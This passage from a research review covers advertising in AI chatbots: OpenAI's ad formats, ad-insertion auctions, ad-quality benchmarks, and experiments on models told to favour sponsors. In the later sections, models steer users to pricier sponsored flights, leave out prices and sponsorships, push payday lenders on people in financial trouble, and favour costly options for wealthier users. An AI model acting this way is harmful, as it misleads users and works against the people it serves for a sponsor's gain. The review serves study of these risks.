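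The findings on bad offers support the idea that people attribute weaker motives to AI, but they are less informative about how people respond to advice that seems good. A passenger can see that the fare has tripled, whereas someone who receives a paid recommendation for a calorie app does not know that a better app exists, and so feels no disappointment that dealing with an AI could reduce.

Bargaining for real money produces a different result. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people divide 100 points, worth 40 yen each, with either another person or an agent built on a GPT language model. One player proposed a division, and the other accepted it or made a counteroffer. They had three stages to agree, and the points lost value at each stage. If the third offer failed, both got nothing. Each participant played ten rounds and received the payoff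 from one chosen at random.

Fu and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people accepted unfair offers from an AI and from a person, although people who excuse greed in a machine should accept the AI's more often. People did accept more of the AI's unfair offers when its earnings might go to another participant. This seems to conflict with the finding that a reminder of the company makes an AI seller less credible, since in both cases someone else benefits from the AI's gains. But the beneficiary in the bargaining game was a fellow participant, who might inspire sympathy. The players also knew what was at stake, whereas a customer has to guess what a salesperson is hiding.

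Other research that Fu and colleagues review is similarly mixed. Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people in a repeated bargaining game rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from humans. Shen and Jin (2024) found that people in imagined consumer negotiations adjusted their counteroffers less when they faced an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. Passengers may therefore also tolerate a high fare because they assume the algorithm knows the going rate, even if they have no view about its motives.

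### How humanlike design changes the inference

If people excuse machines because machines seem to have no intentions, they should be less forgiving of a machine that resembles a person. Garvey and colleagues found that people see stronger intentions in an AI agent when it is made more humanlike. People give a robot with a human body shape and face more credit for an unexpectedly good offer than they give a machine without these features. By the same logic, they should blame the robot more for a bad offer.

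*Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (2025) reports five experiments on robot salesclerks and their social presence, the feeling of being with another social being. Humanlike robots that tried to persuade customers seemed less sincere, and this affected customers' attitudes and behaviour. A human appearance apparently encourages people to judge a robot as they would a human salesperson.

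Ischen and colleagues reasoned the opposite way, that people who find an assistant humanlike may assume it has social motives, such as wanting to help, and so may think less about selling. In a preregistered experiment in Dutch, 450 people used a virtual assistant by text, by voice, or by voice with the conversation also shown on a screen. Participants found the text assistant more humanlike, although the researchers had expected the voice to seem more human. That perception improved their attitude to the brand and raised their intention to buy.

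In the same experiment, spoken conversation demanded more mental effort than text, and the extra effort went with greater persuasion knowledge. Ischen and colleagues had expected the effort to leave people less able to recognise a persuasion attempt. These are again indirect effects. Overall, Ischen (2022) reports in *Persuasive agents*, people recognised the selling intent equally well in text and voice, and were equally likely to consider buying the brand. Other influences can cancel out an indirect effect, so the avatar's advantage in the live-stream study need not mean higher purchase intention overall.

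Humanlike design can thus make people like an assistant more but also think harder about its motives. Which effect is stronger may depend on how obvious the sale is. When a robot clerk presses customers to buy, they have a reason to look for a motive, and a human face suggests that there is one. When an assistant mentions a brand in ordinary conversation, customers may notice only that the assistant is pleasant. This would reconcile the findings, but the experiments also differ in other ways, including whether people dealt with a robot or a virtual assistant.

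*Chatbot ads with a human touch* (2024) tested a chatbot's advertising on 414 people, separately varying whether its profile looked human or mechanical, how interactive its messages were, and whether the advertisement told a story or listed facts. High interactivity improved attitudes to the chatbot and the advertisement because the conversation was less likely to fall short of people's expectations. Stories worked by absorbing people. When the chatbot looked like a machine, combining a more interactive conversation with a story made the advertising more persuasive by increasing social presence.

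This combination resembles today's chatbots, which usually have no face but converse fluently. Their humanlike conversation might make them seem warm, and their mechanical appearance might keep people from looking for a motive. The experiment supports only the claim about warmth, since its explanation for the result is social presence rather than lower suspicion.

Across the studies in Ischen's thesis, conversational agents changed attitudes and behaviour about as much as interactive websites did, so conversation does not automatically make an assistant more persuasive. The thesis predates ChatGPT, and more fluent chatbots might persuade more. People who trusted an agent more also tended to have a better opinion of the brand and a stronger intention to buy.

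### From lower suspicion to sales

Most of these experiments measured ratings. Hwang and colleagues studied credibility, while the experiments on live-stream sellers, voice assistants and AI-made advertisements asked people if they intended to buy. *AI vs. Human Streamers* warns that these intentions often differ from actual purchases. Participants may also understate their doubts about AI to seem open to new technology. Players in the bargaining experiment made decisions that cost them money, but they were not buying anything.

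However, RTInsights' *Credible Chatbots Outperform Humans* (2019) describes a study of actual sales, which fell by more than 79.7% when customers knew that the seller was a chatbot. Research cited by Bui suggests that such losses may occur because customers think a chatbot knows less and has less empathy than a human seller. A customer can therefore believe that a machine has no hidden motive and still not want to buy from it.

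People's reluctance to deal with a machine that is trying to sell something may be less of a handicap for an AI adviser in 2026 than it was for a sales chatbot in 2019. A person who asks a chatbot for a diet plan has already decided that its advice is worth having, and has not had to overcome that reluctance.

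## How advertising gets into AI answers

When someone asks a chatbot for a diet plan, an advertisement for a calorie app could appear in several ways. The most obvious is a labelled box below the plan, and the least obvious is a line in the plan itself. This table lists advertising formats roughly in order from easiest to hardest to distinguish from advice.

| Format | Who pays | Who writes the words | What the user sees |
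|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled advertisement beside the answer | The advertiser pays the AI company per showing or per click | The advertiser, sometimes with AI tools that adapt the wording | A box marked as sponsored, apart from the answer |
| Sponsored item ranked first | A seller pays for the position | The seller or the AI system | A list whose order looks like a judgement of merit |
| Branded AI conversation | A business sponsors the chat | An AI system working from the business's material | A chat marked as advertising |
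| Recommendation written into the answer | An advertiser pays the operator | The AI system, following the operator's instructions | Ordinary advice, unless the operator adds a label |
| Marketing aimed at chatbots | A business pays its own marketers and the AI company gets nothing | Marketers write the web page and the AI system writes the answer | Ordinary advice, perhaps with a link |

By late 2026, ChatGPT showed labelled advertisements, and OpenAI was testing branded conversations in it. Paid recommendations written into the answer were still mainly a research subject. Although a branded conversation is labelled and a paid position in a list may not be, a long and helpful conversation can feel more like advice than a list does.

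### Labelled advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. It showed them to logged-in adults in the United States who used the Free tier or Go, a low-cost subscription, but not to users of its more expensive plans. In its announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it would label every advertisement as sponsored and separate it visually from the answer. In the announcement's sample screen, ChatGPT gives tips for planning a potluck, and below them is a grocer's advertisement for an enchilada kit, with a price and a cooking time.

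Advertisers supply the titles, descriptions and images. OpenAI's *Create ads for ChatGPT* advises them to write many versions, each with a different angle, so that the system can find more relevant conversations for them. OpenAI then chooses among the advertisements using the topic of the conversation and, where settings allow, the user's past chats and reactions to earlier advertisements. Qiu and Mei describe the selection as a second-price auction weighted by relevance, in which the runner-up's bid sets the winner's price. An advertisement that suits the conversation can therefore beat a less relevant one with a higher bid. OpenAI gives advertisers totals of views and clicks but no access to the chats.

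The promise about answers covers only the effect of advertisements, not other commercial influences, such as marketing on the web pages that ChatGPT reads. Users can't check the promise from a single reply, but researchers could test it by asking the same questions from free accounts with and without advertisements and comparing how often the answers name advertisers' products. This is possible because free users can turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer daily messages. The comparison would miss any favouritism that affected both groups of accounts.

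OpenAI reported on 26 March that the test had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the advertisements. It did not explain how it measured trust. People may leave an advertisement on the screen because they like it, ignore it or haven't noticed it, so a low dismissal rate is weak evidence that they accept the advertising.

Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, doubted that the format would stay so modest. He compared it to early advertising on Google and Facebook and noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to deal with users. The company soon did both. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reported that in October 2026 OpenAI confirmed it was testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT processes a request. Keys (2026), in *ChatGPT to begin displaying image-based ad spots*, reported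 that image-based advertising would start in the United States the same month.

Changing the wording of advertisements may matter more for persuasion. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published on 10 November, allow the company's AI tools to adapt an advertiser's material to the context of a user's conversation. An advertisement for the calorie app could mention protein to a user who has just asked about building muscle. Depending on the advertiser's settings, the tools can apply the new wording automatically. The advertiser is responsible for the accuracy of AI-written wording. The terms forbid advertisers from using the tools to reveal or imply access to private information about a user, which limits how personal the wording can be.

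OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) also allow the company to remove advertisements that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice closely enough for users to mistake them for part of the product. The label and this rule keep the advertisement distinct from the answer. Tailored wording weakens that distinction, because an advertisement reads more like further advice when it closely matches the user's question.

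### Where the advertisements appear

OpenAI announced expansions to Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March and to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea in May. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the IPA, a British trade body for advertising agencies, reports a further expansion to 31 European markets.

The company also loosened its limits on subject matter. At launch it kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. In April it stopped automatically blocking them from conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. A spokesperson said that OpenAI was not widely including ads in these conversations but might do so in limited circumstances (Marketing Brew, *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*). The company changed its rules four times between March and mid-August (Southern,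 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). It now considers approved health and financial advertisers in the United States case by case, and allows licensed American lawyers to advertise.

In September OpenAI made explicit that it may refuse advertisements that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. The ads users see can therefore reflect OpenAI's interests as well as their own.

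Under the rules of 20 November, OpenAI still refuses political, gambling, alcohol and dating advertisements. It also keeps advertisements out of conversations that reveal grief, serious financial hardship, a sensitive health condition or an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The rules allow general nutrition products and workout programmes that make no medical claims, so the maker of a calorie app could probably advertise beside an ordinary diet plan, but a seller of diet pills could not. The app's advertisement should not appear if the user mentioned an eating disorder. OpenAI applies these rules mostly through automated systems with human oversight, so a user's protection depends on how well software recognises a sensitive conversation.

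Only people on the free or cheaper plans see advertisements, because the more expensive plans carry none. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, a large-scale analysis published by the Brookings Institution in October 2026, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa examined who sees advertisements on these plans. Exposure also varies by subject. In *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*, Southern reported in September 2026 that advertisements appeared in 47% of US desktop users' conversations about video games and were becoming more common in conversations about retail.

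Advertisements do not always match the conversation. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports advertisements in conversations that had nothing to do with the product. Such mismatches annoy users but probably mislead few, because an advertisement for car insurance under a diet plan is easy to recognise. As the matching improves, users may find it harder to tell advertisements from advice.

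### Other companies' positions

Google sells space in its AI search through its existing advertising system. Qiu and Mei report that by May 2026 advertisements from ordinary search and shopping campaigns were eligible to appear with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on Google's results pages. When an advertisement appears inside a summary, a label separates it from the text on either side, whereas in ChatGPT's launch format the whole answer was on one side of the advertisement. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports November advertisement counts for both AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

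Microsoft chooses Copilot's advertisements based on the whole conversation in the session. Its system introduces each one with what Microsoft calls an "ad voice", a passage that explains how the advertisement relates to what the user has been discussing. The passage is outside the answer, but it does some of what a salesperson does by giving the user a reason to care about the advertiser's offer.

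Meta's approach is less direct. Its assistant helps people find products, and Meta may use their conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements they see elsewhere on its platforms. Qiu and Mei found no official statement that advertisers can pay to appear in the assistant's answers. A user might ask Meta AI about losing weight and later see an advertisement for the calorie app on Instagram, with no sign of the conversation that prompted it.

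The survey does not cover Amazon, which could gain in more ways than most chatbot companies because it sells advertising, sells its own products and runs an online store.

Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertising, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers, and no product placements that the user did not ask for. OpenAI has made a similar commitment to unbiased answers, but Anthropic has no advertisers in Claude whose interests could conflict with its commitment.

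### Sponsored items at the top of a list

When a chatbot lists five calorie apps, users may reasonably assume the best one comes first. A seller who paid for the top spot would benefit from that assumption, as in the placement version of Salvi and colleagues' book experiment.

The large companies have not documented selling this kind of position within a chatbot's own recommendations. ChatGPT ranks competing advertisements, but in the separate sponsored area. Perplexity, an AI search company, shows product cards and lets American users buy through it, but says advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products. Fees on purchases are another possible source of bias. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have also built ways to shop or pay through their assistants. If an assistant's operator earned a fee on those purchases, it would gain from ranking the products it could sell above others.

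The order in which products are listed can also influence AI systems that shop on a user's behalf. Allouah and colleagues (2026), cited by Qiu and Mei, found that shopping agents tended to favour items in certain positions and items the platform endorsed. The user would then see only the agent's choice, not the list it chose from.

### Conversations with a brand's AI

In January 2026, before it launched any advertising, OpenAI showed a mock-up of a branded conversation. In it, a user planning a trip to Santa Fe sees an advertisement for a cottage rental business, with an option to chat with the business's own bot. Willison (2026), a software developer, remarked that the advertiser could presumably influence the answers in such a chat as much as it liked.

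On 16 September 2026 OpenAI began to test the idea as Sponsored Agents, which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with an AI agent that the business sponsors, and ask about the product's specifications or uses. Choi (2026) reported on the South Korean news site iNews24 that the test involved selected American advertisers and that OpenAI clearly marked these chats as advertising. OpenAI also said that it kept the chats separate from ChatGPT's independent answers and from the user's earlier conversations.

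In November OpenAI added Business Agents for eligible American online shops and service businesses. OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* presents them alongside a service that lets a company claim a profile and manage its information. OpenAI's advertising terms describe a Business Agent as an AI-generated representative of an advertiser. Advertisers can give OpenAI's advertising tools material such as sales scripts and guidelines on tone, so a brand can shape the conversation without writing each reply. Business Agents were free at launch, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT*. A business gains from what its agent recommends even if it pays OpenAI nothing.

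If Hwang and colleagues are right about reminders of the company, a brand's name on the chat should make users wary. But the chat is in an app they otherwise use for independent advice, and the agent can respond to each doubt as it comes up. A user might at first treat the calorie app's agent as a salesperson but, after ten helpful replies about protein, treat it as a dietitian.

Conversational advertising already exists elsewhere. The Keyword describes a gift-finding chatbot for the British retailer Boots. The advertising company Smartly runs chatbots of this kind on Meta's platforms and claims that the format was nearly five times as effective at driving sales as standard Meta advertisements. But Smartly sells the format, and people willing to answer a chatbot's questions about gifts may already be closer to buying.

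### Recommendations written into the answer

The simplest way to put an advertisement into an answer is to instruct the model to include it, as Tang and colleagues did with their hidden instruction. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) uses a more specific prompt. After an advertiser wins an auction, the prompt instructs the model to answer the user's question in exactly three sentences while advertising the winner. The model must name the advertiser exactly once and keep the advertising from dominating the answer. It must also connect the answer and the advertisement "very naturally", rather than answer first and add the advertisement afterwards.

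Other researchers have proposed auctions in which advertisers bid to influence each successive word or passage. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, object that repeated bidding slows the answer and can expose private questions to advertisers. A model that writes the advertisement as it goes may also make false claims about the product. Their own method leaves the answer alone and inserts fixed advertisements between its passages:

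1. The model writes an ordinary answer without advertising.
2. The platform treats the gaps between passages as possible places for an advertisement.
3. Advertisers submit their wording in advance and bid on broad categories, called genres, such as food or hotels.
4. The platform estimates the probability that a reader at each gap is interested in each genre. The researchers call this probability coherence.
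5. It multiplies each bid by the matching probability and adds the results, which gives the estimated value of that advertisement in that gap.
6. It chooses the combination with the highest total value, allowing one advertisement per gap and one gap per advertiser.
7. It inserts the chosen advertisements, marks them, and charges each winner for the value that other advertisers lose because of it.

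In symbols, the estimated value of advertiser i's advertisement in gap j is the sum over all genres g of:

bid(i, g) × coherence(g, j)

Suppose the platform wants to fill two gaps in a diet plan, one after the meals and another after the workout schedule. After the meals, a reader is interested in food with a probability of 0.8 and in fitness with a probability of 0.2. After the workout schedule, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. These figures and those in the table are invented for illustration. Bids and values are in cents per showing.

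| Advertiser | Bid for food | Bid for fitness | Value after the meals | Value after the workout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie app | 9 | 4 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Meal kit | 8 | 0 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Running shoes | 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

For example, placing the calorie app after the meals has a value of 9 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 8.0. The best combination puts the app there and the shoes after the workout, for a total of 12.5.

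To find the app's price, the platform works out what the other advertisers would receive without it. The meal kit would take the first gap and the shoes would keep the second, for a total of 6.4 + 4.5 = 10.9 cents. With the app present, the others receive only the shoes' 4.5 cents, so the app pays the difference, 6.4 cents. Without the shoes, the meal kit would take the first gap and the app would move to the second, again for a total of 10.9 cents. With the shoes present, the others receive the app's 8.0 cents, so the shoe company pays 2.9 cents.

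Economists call this a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction. A winner's price depends on the other bids, so advertisers normally have no reason to bid less than a showing is worth to them. Here that guarantee is only approximate, for two reasons. An airline may value business travellers more than tourists but can submit just one bid for the whole "airlines" genre, and the platform may misjudge what a reader is interested in. Xu and colleagues prove that an advertiser can gain at most 2(ε₁ + ε₂)v by bidding dishonestly, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the largest errors from these two sources and v is the highest possible value of a showing. If the errors add up to 0.05 and v is 10 cents, an advertiser can gain at most 1 cent per answer.

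The auction is fast enough to be practical, taking about 1.25 seconds on an ordinary laptop with 100,000 simulated advertisers and 100 gaps. To estimate coherence, the researchers asked language models to rate how well each of ten genres suited each of 31 insertion points, then compared the ratings with those of 36 people. The best models' ratings correlated with the human average at about 0.66, compared with 0.31 for a simpler method based on similarity of meaning.

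The main benefit for users is that the platform can check and label the advertisement, because its wording is fixed before anyone asks a question. The surrounding advice also stays as the model first wrote it. But the method cannot guarantee that this advice was neutral, and it depends on the platform showing the label. In a small survey by Xu and colleagues in China in April 2025, only 2 of 48 participants (4.2%) considered advertisements in chatbot answers acceptable. Concerns about trust and objectivity were the most common theme in the participants' comments.

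### How researchers score the results

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *GEM-BENCH*, a standard set of tests for answers that contain advertisements. They compared Tang and colleagues' hidden-instruction method with several methods that first write an ad-free answer, then insert an advertisement, choosing the ad and position that least disturb the answer's flow. Most versions then rewrite the result to make it smoother. A language model graded the answers on qualities such as accuracy, naturalness and trust.

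The trust score combines how credible the whole answer seems with how much bias the advertisement appears to introduce. The judge rates each as bad, moderate or good, and together the ratings give a score of 0, 30, 60 or 90. On questions about travel, recipes and software, the hidden-instruction method averaged 55 and the best insert-afterwards method averaged 70. Both did badly on product searches, at 23 and 37. The hidden instruction had a higher estimated click rate on product searches, at 42% compared with 35% to 39% for the other methods, so an operator that cared most about clicks might still prefer it. Inserting the advertisement afterwards also used about twice as much generated text, which makes it more expensive.

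The trust score measures whether an answer looks biased, not whether payment changed it. An operator could raise the score by choosing advertisements that suit the user better, or by making the same advertisements harder to recognise. A system trained to maximise the score might therefore learn to keep users' trust without deserving it.

Language models can be inconsistent judges. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models pairs of answers that differed only in where the advertisement appeared. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Hu and colleagues asked their judge to grade answers rather than choose between two, and human participants broadly agreed with its grades. Their ranking of the methods may well hold, though small differences in the scores deserve less confidence.

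Ai and colleagues also collected 18,576 human judgements on 258 conversations. Each conversation had four versions, with the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People saw the advertisement both with and without a sponsorship label. They tended to like an answer less overall when the advertisement's position made it more visible. Labelling the advertisement shifted their preferred position towards the end of the answer. Operators therefore have a commercial reason not to label advertisements, because they can put an unlabelled one in the middle of the advice with less risk of annoying users.

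### Marketing that the AI reads first

Commercial material can also enter an answer without the operator selling anything. Many AI systems search the web or call outside tools before they reply, so the model processes text written by third parties along with the user's question and the operator's instructions.

Some tools already include advertising. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. The researchers collected 6,499 advertisements from 226 servers and checked each for five pieces of information about the advertisement. All five were missing from 42.2% of the advertisements. Only 7.6% of responses to general queries and 16.4% of responses to commercial queries contained an explicit disclosure. If an agent does not recognize an advertisement, it may present the claim as something it found.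 The user would then receive a paid recommendation even though the company running the agent took no money for it.

Changing the topic of the query made no difference to the advertisements for 45% of the tools, while 29% replaced their advertisements almost entirely. An agent looking for calorie apps might discard an unrelated advertisement, but one that closely matches the query is more likely to end up in the answer.

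Marketers also write web pages in the hope that chatbots will repeat or cite them, which is called generative engine optimisation. It adapts search engine optimisation, which aims to make pages appear high in search results. The maker of a calorie app might publish a comparison of calorie apps, with clear headings and quotable statistics, in which its own app comes out best. Qiu and Mei cite research by Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) showing that such techniques can make chosen sources more visible in AI answers. Allouah and colleagues found that sellers could gain market share among shopping agents by changing their product descriptions.

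The practice has quickly become ordinary marketing. In August 2026, the website that published Southern's article on health advertising was promoting a webinar on how the pet-food brand Freshpet had earned citations in Google's AI Overviews. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents*, reported that OpenAI's new business profiles let companies see how often ChatGPT mentions them, which gives marketers a way to measure their progress. Qiu and Mei cite a 12-month analysis of 973 online shops in which visitors who arrived through unpaid ChatGPT links were more likely to buy, and spent more per visit, than those who came from paid social media advertising. These visitors may already have been readier to buy, but marketers would still want to reach them.

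Much of this is harmless, and an accurate, well-organised product page can improve an answer. But the chatbot may leave out the signs that show users whose page it used. Someone who visits the app maker's website sees its logo and expects it to praise its own product. When a chatbot condenses the same page into "many users find this app the easiest to use", the praise reads as the chatbot's own conclusion. This can happen even if OpenAI keeps its promise about advertisements and Anthropic keeps Claude free of them.

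## What AI models do when told to favour a sponsor

People who trust a chatbot because they think machines have no motives expect its advice to stay the same whoever profits from it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was true of 23 models. They had each model act as the assistant on a flight-booking website and showed it two flights from New York to Mumbai with similar schedules. One cost $500 to $699. The other cost $1,200 to $1,500 and was on an airline that sponsored the website. The researchers chose the airlines at random so that any bias for or against a particular airline would not affect the averages.

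The hidden instruction was a mild request, either to "please prioritize displaying flights" from the sponsoring airlines or to try to guide customers towards them. The wording made no significant difference. When a user asked for a flight, 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time.

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models were following instructions and that the test does not show deployed chatbots steering anyone. That is true, and OpenAI has promised that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. But a user who believes machines are neutral is relying on the model not to follow such instructions. The post also points out that the cheapest flight is not always the best, since a wealthy traveller may be happy to pay more for a better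 airline. This is a fair criticism of how the test defines the user's interest, though only a strong preference would justify paying twice as much for a similar schedule.

### Seven conflicts of interest

The choice between two flights is one of seven situations in which Wu and colleagues think a sponsor's interest can conflict with the user's. They drew on US advertising law and on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which are to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. In each situation the model can serve the sponsor by breaking at least one of these rules:

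1. Two products are equally good, and the model recommends the sponsored one although it costs more.
2. The user asks to buy from another company, and the model brings up the sponsored product anyway.
3. The model compares the two products and uses lies or flattering language to favour the sponsored one.
4. The model recommends a sponsored product without mentioning the sponsorship.
5. The sponsored product has a flaw, such as a high price, and the model leaves it out.
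6. The user brings a task that the model can do itself, and the model recommends a sponsored service for it.
7. The sponsored service is likely to harm the user, and the model recommends it.

In one test, researchers had the user name the cheaper airline and ask to book it. Every model brought up the sponsored flight at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops. But Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one in about 95% of these replies, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. An impartial assistant would favour the sponsored flight at most half the time, because the airlines were chosen at random.

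On average, the models left out the price in 21% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, and the sponsorship in 65%. Older or weaker models accounted for most of the high rates of price omission. The researchers call leaving out the sponsorship "concealment", which may suggest more intent than there was. The instructions did not tell the models to hide the sponsorship and the user had not asked about it, though the user is left uninformed whether or not the omission was intended.

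In the last two situations, the model had instructions to promote sponsors only when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. In one, the user asked for help with a maths problem, and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. In the other, users were in financial trouble, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans. One of these users needed insulin for a younger brother, and another had gambled away their savings.

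The table gives rates for four of the models, averaged across types of user where the results varied.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Brought up the sponsored flight without mentioning the sponsorship | Added a sponsored study service to a maths answer | Suggested a sponsored payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 25% | 0–1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | 39% | at least 60% |
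| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | 47% | at least 60% |

The second column counts only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. No model did best on every measure. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely to recommend the expensive flight, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast favoured the sponsor most and was the most open about it. Users therefore can't judge a model's neutrality by how candid it seems. All the models solved the maths problems, so none withheld help to send the user to a sponsor.

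Claude's refusal to promote payday lenders shows that a model can weigh a sponsorship instruction against harm, though the other nine models in that test rarely did. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for models in use at the end of 2026.

### Richer users get the expensive flight

The models recommended the sponsored flight to users with high-status jobs 64% of the time and to users in less privileged circumstances 49% of the time. The gap was 57 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro. The two groups also had different reasons for travelling, so the models may have reacted partly to the purpose of the trip. For example, a neurosurgeon might be going to a concert, while a warehouse worker was travelling for a family emergency.

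A follow-up test removed this ambiguity by telling the model how much money the user had and what commission the website would earn. Wu and colleagues then fitted a formula to the models' choices:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c₀ − c₁) / w + γ × r × c₁)

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the cheaper one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The parameter α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor. After rescaling to make the two comparable, β measures how much the cost to the user matters and γ measures how much the commission matters. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

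If the flights cost $1,350 and $600, the $750 difference is 15% of the wealth of a user with $5,000, but less than 0.4% for a user with $200,000. A model with a high β will therefore protect the poorer user much more. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 3 Pro had a β of 2.57 and a γ of 0.01, so the website's commission had almost no effect on it. GPT-5.1 had a β of 0.81 and a γ of 0.35. Most models responded more to the user's finances than to the size of the commission.

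The models still recommended the expensive flight 21% of the time on average when users could afford only the cheaper one, and 32% of the time when users could afford neither.

Some models also favour expensive options for wealthy users without being asked to sell anything. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) reports 325,000 experiments in which 13 AI agents chose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Given identical requests, eight agents systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users. Some did so even when told to find the cheapest option. Agents could also infer wealth from unrelated emails. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect, although an earlier Claude model had been among the least willing to favour a sponsor.

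This makes the flight-booking rates harder to interpret. Every trial by Wu and colleagues included a sponsorship instruction, so the results don't show how often the same models would have offered a neurosurgeon the $1,350 flight without one. Qiu and Mei's measure of commercial influence would subtract that baseline rate. For wealthy users, some of the apparent favouritism towards sponsors may come from an assumption that rich people like to spend.

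### Repeating the test on twelve models

Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the experiments in May 2026 for *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). They tested ten models whose weights anyone can download and two from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They ran each experiment 100 times on each model.

All twelve models recommended the expensive flight at least some of the time, from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten downloadable models did so more often for wealthier users. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points.

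The payday-loan result was even stronger than in the original study. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the other models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts came from a search for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against such loans could also be counted as promotion. Maier and colleagues estimate that this inflated the figures by less than 2%, but they checked only 30 replies, too few to rule out an error several times larger.

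Only three of the twelve models favoured the sponsor more than half the time, contrary to the original claim that most do. The ten downloadable models averaged 47%. GPT-4o's rate was 45%, well below what the original figures implied, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. Maier and colleagues also report a close match for GPT-3.5 between their α of 0.81 and the original 0.86. The match is weaker than it looks, because the original figure appears to be a probability, while theirs is an input to σ and corresponds to a probability of about 69%.

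The averages also depend on which language model classifies the replies. GPT-4o classified 47% of the downloadable models' replies as recommending the sponsored flight, while two other judges classified 65% and 71% of the same replies that way. In an early version of the reproduction, the judge could read each model's private reasoning as well as its answer. It counted the word "sponsoring" in that reasoning as telling the user, so the measured rate of hidden sponsorship was only 3%. The evidence that models often favour sponsors is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

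### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues then tested four short requests that a user could add to the question. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
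| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Requesting a table worked best, but the prompt also included an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone worked nearly as well with the downloadable models, so the table may have contributed little. The instruction suits flights, which travellers can often compare on price, but it would be less useful for choosing a calorie app, because many are free and the differences that matter are harder to rank.

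The user also has to think of asking for a neutral comparison. Someone who believes that machines have no stake in their advice has no reason to ask, so the remedy misses the people whom this belief leaves most exposed. Maier and colleagues propose that schools teach students to ask, and they expect price-comparison services to limit how much sponsors can overcharge. They acknowledge that neither would do much for someone who needs money urgently and accepts the first lender a chatbot names.

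A comparison also covers only the options the model includes. In the experiment, the text given to the model already contained both flights. A chatbot that searches for apps or hotels itself could produce a balanced table that omits a sponsor's strongest competitor.

### Whom the assistant works for

In all the flight tests, the model was the booking website's assistant. People expect an airline's salesperson to promote the airline, and a model may have learned similar expectations from text about such jobs. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) cites *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) as an experiment that varied whom a shopping agent represents. Wadi and Ma found that the role assigned to a model can itself produce a bias towards sponsored products. An assistant on a shop's website and one that the user has hired might therefore give different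 advice about the same products, even if both run on the same model.

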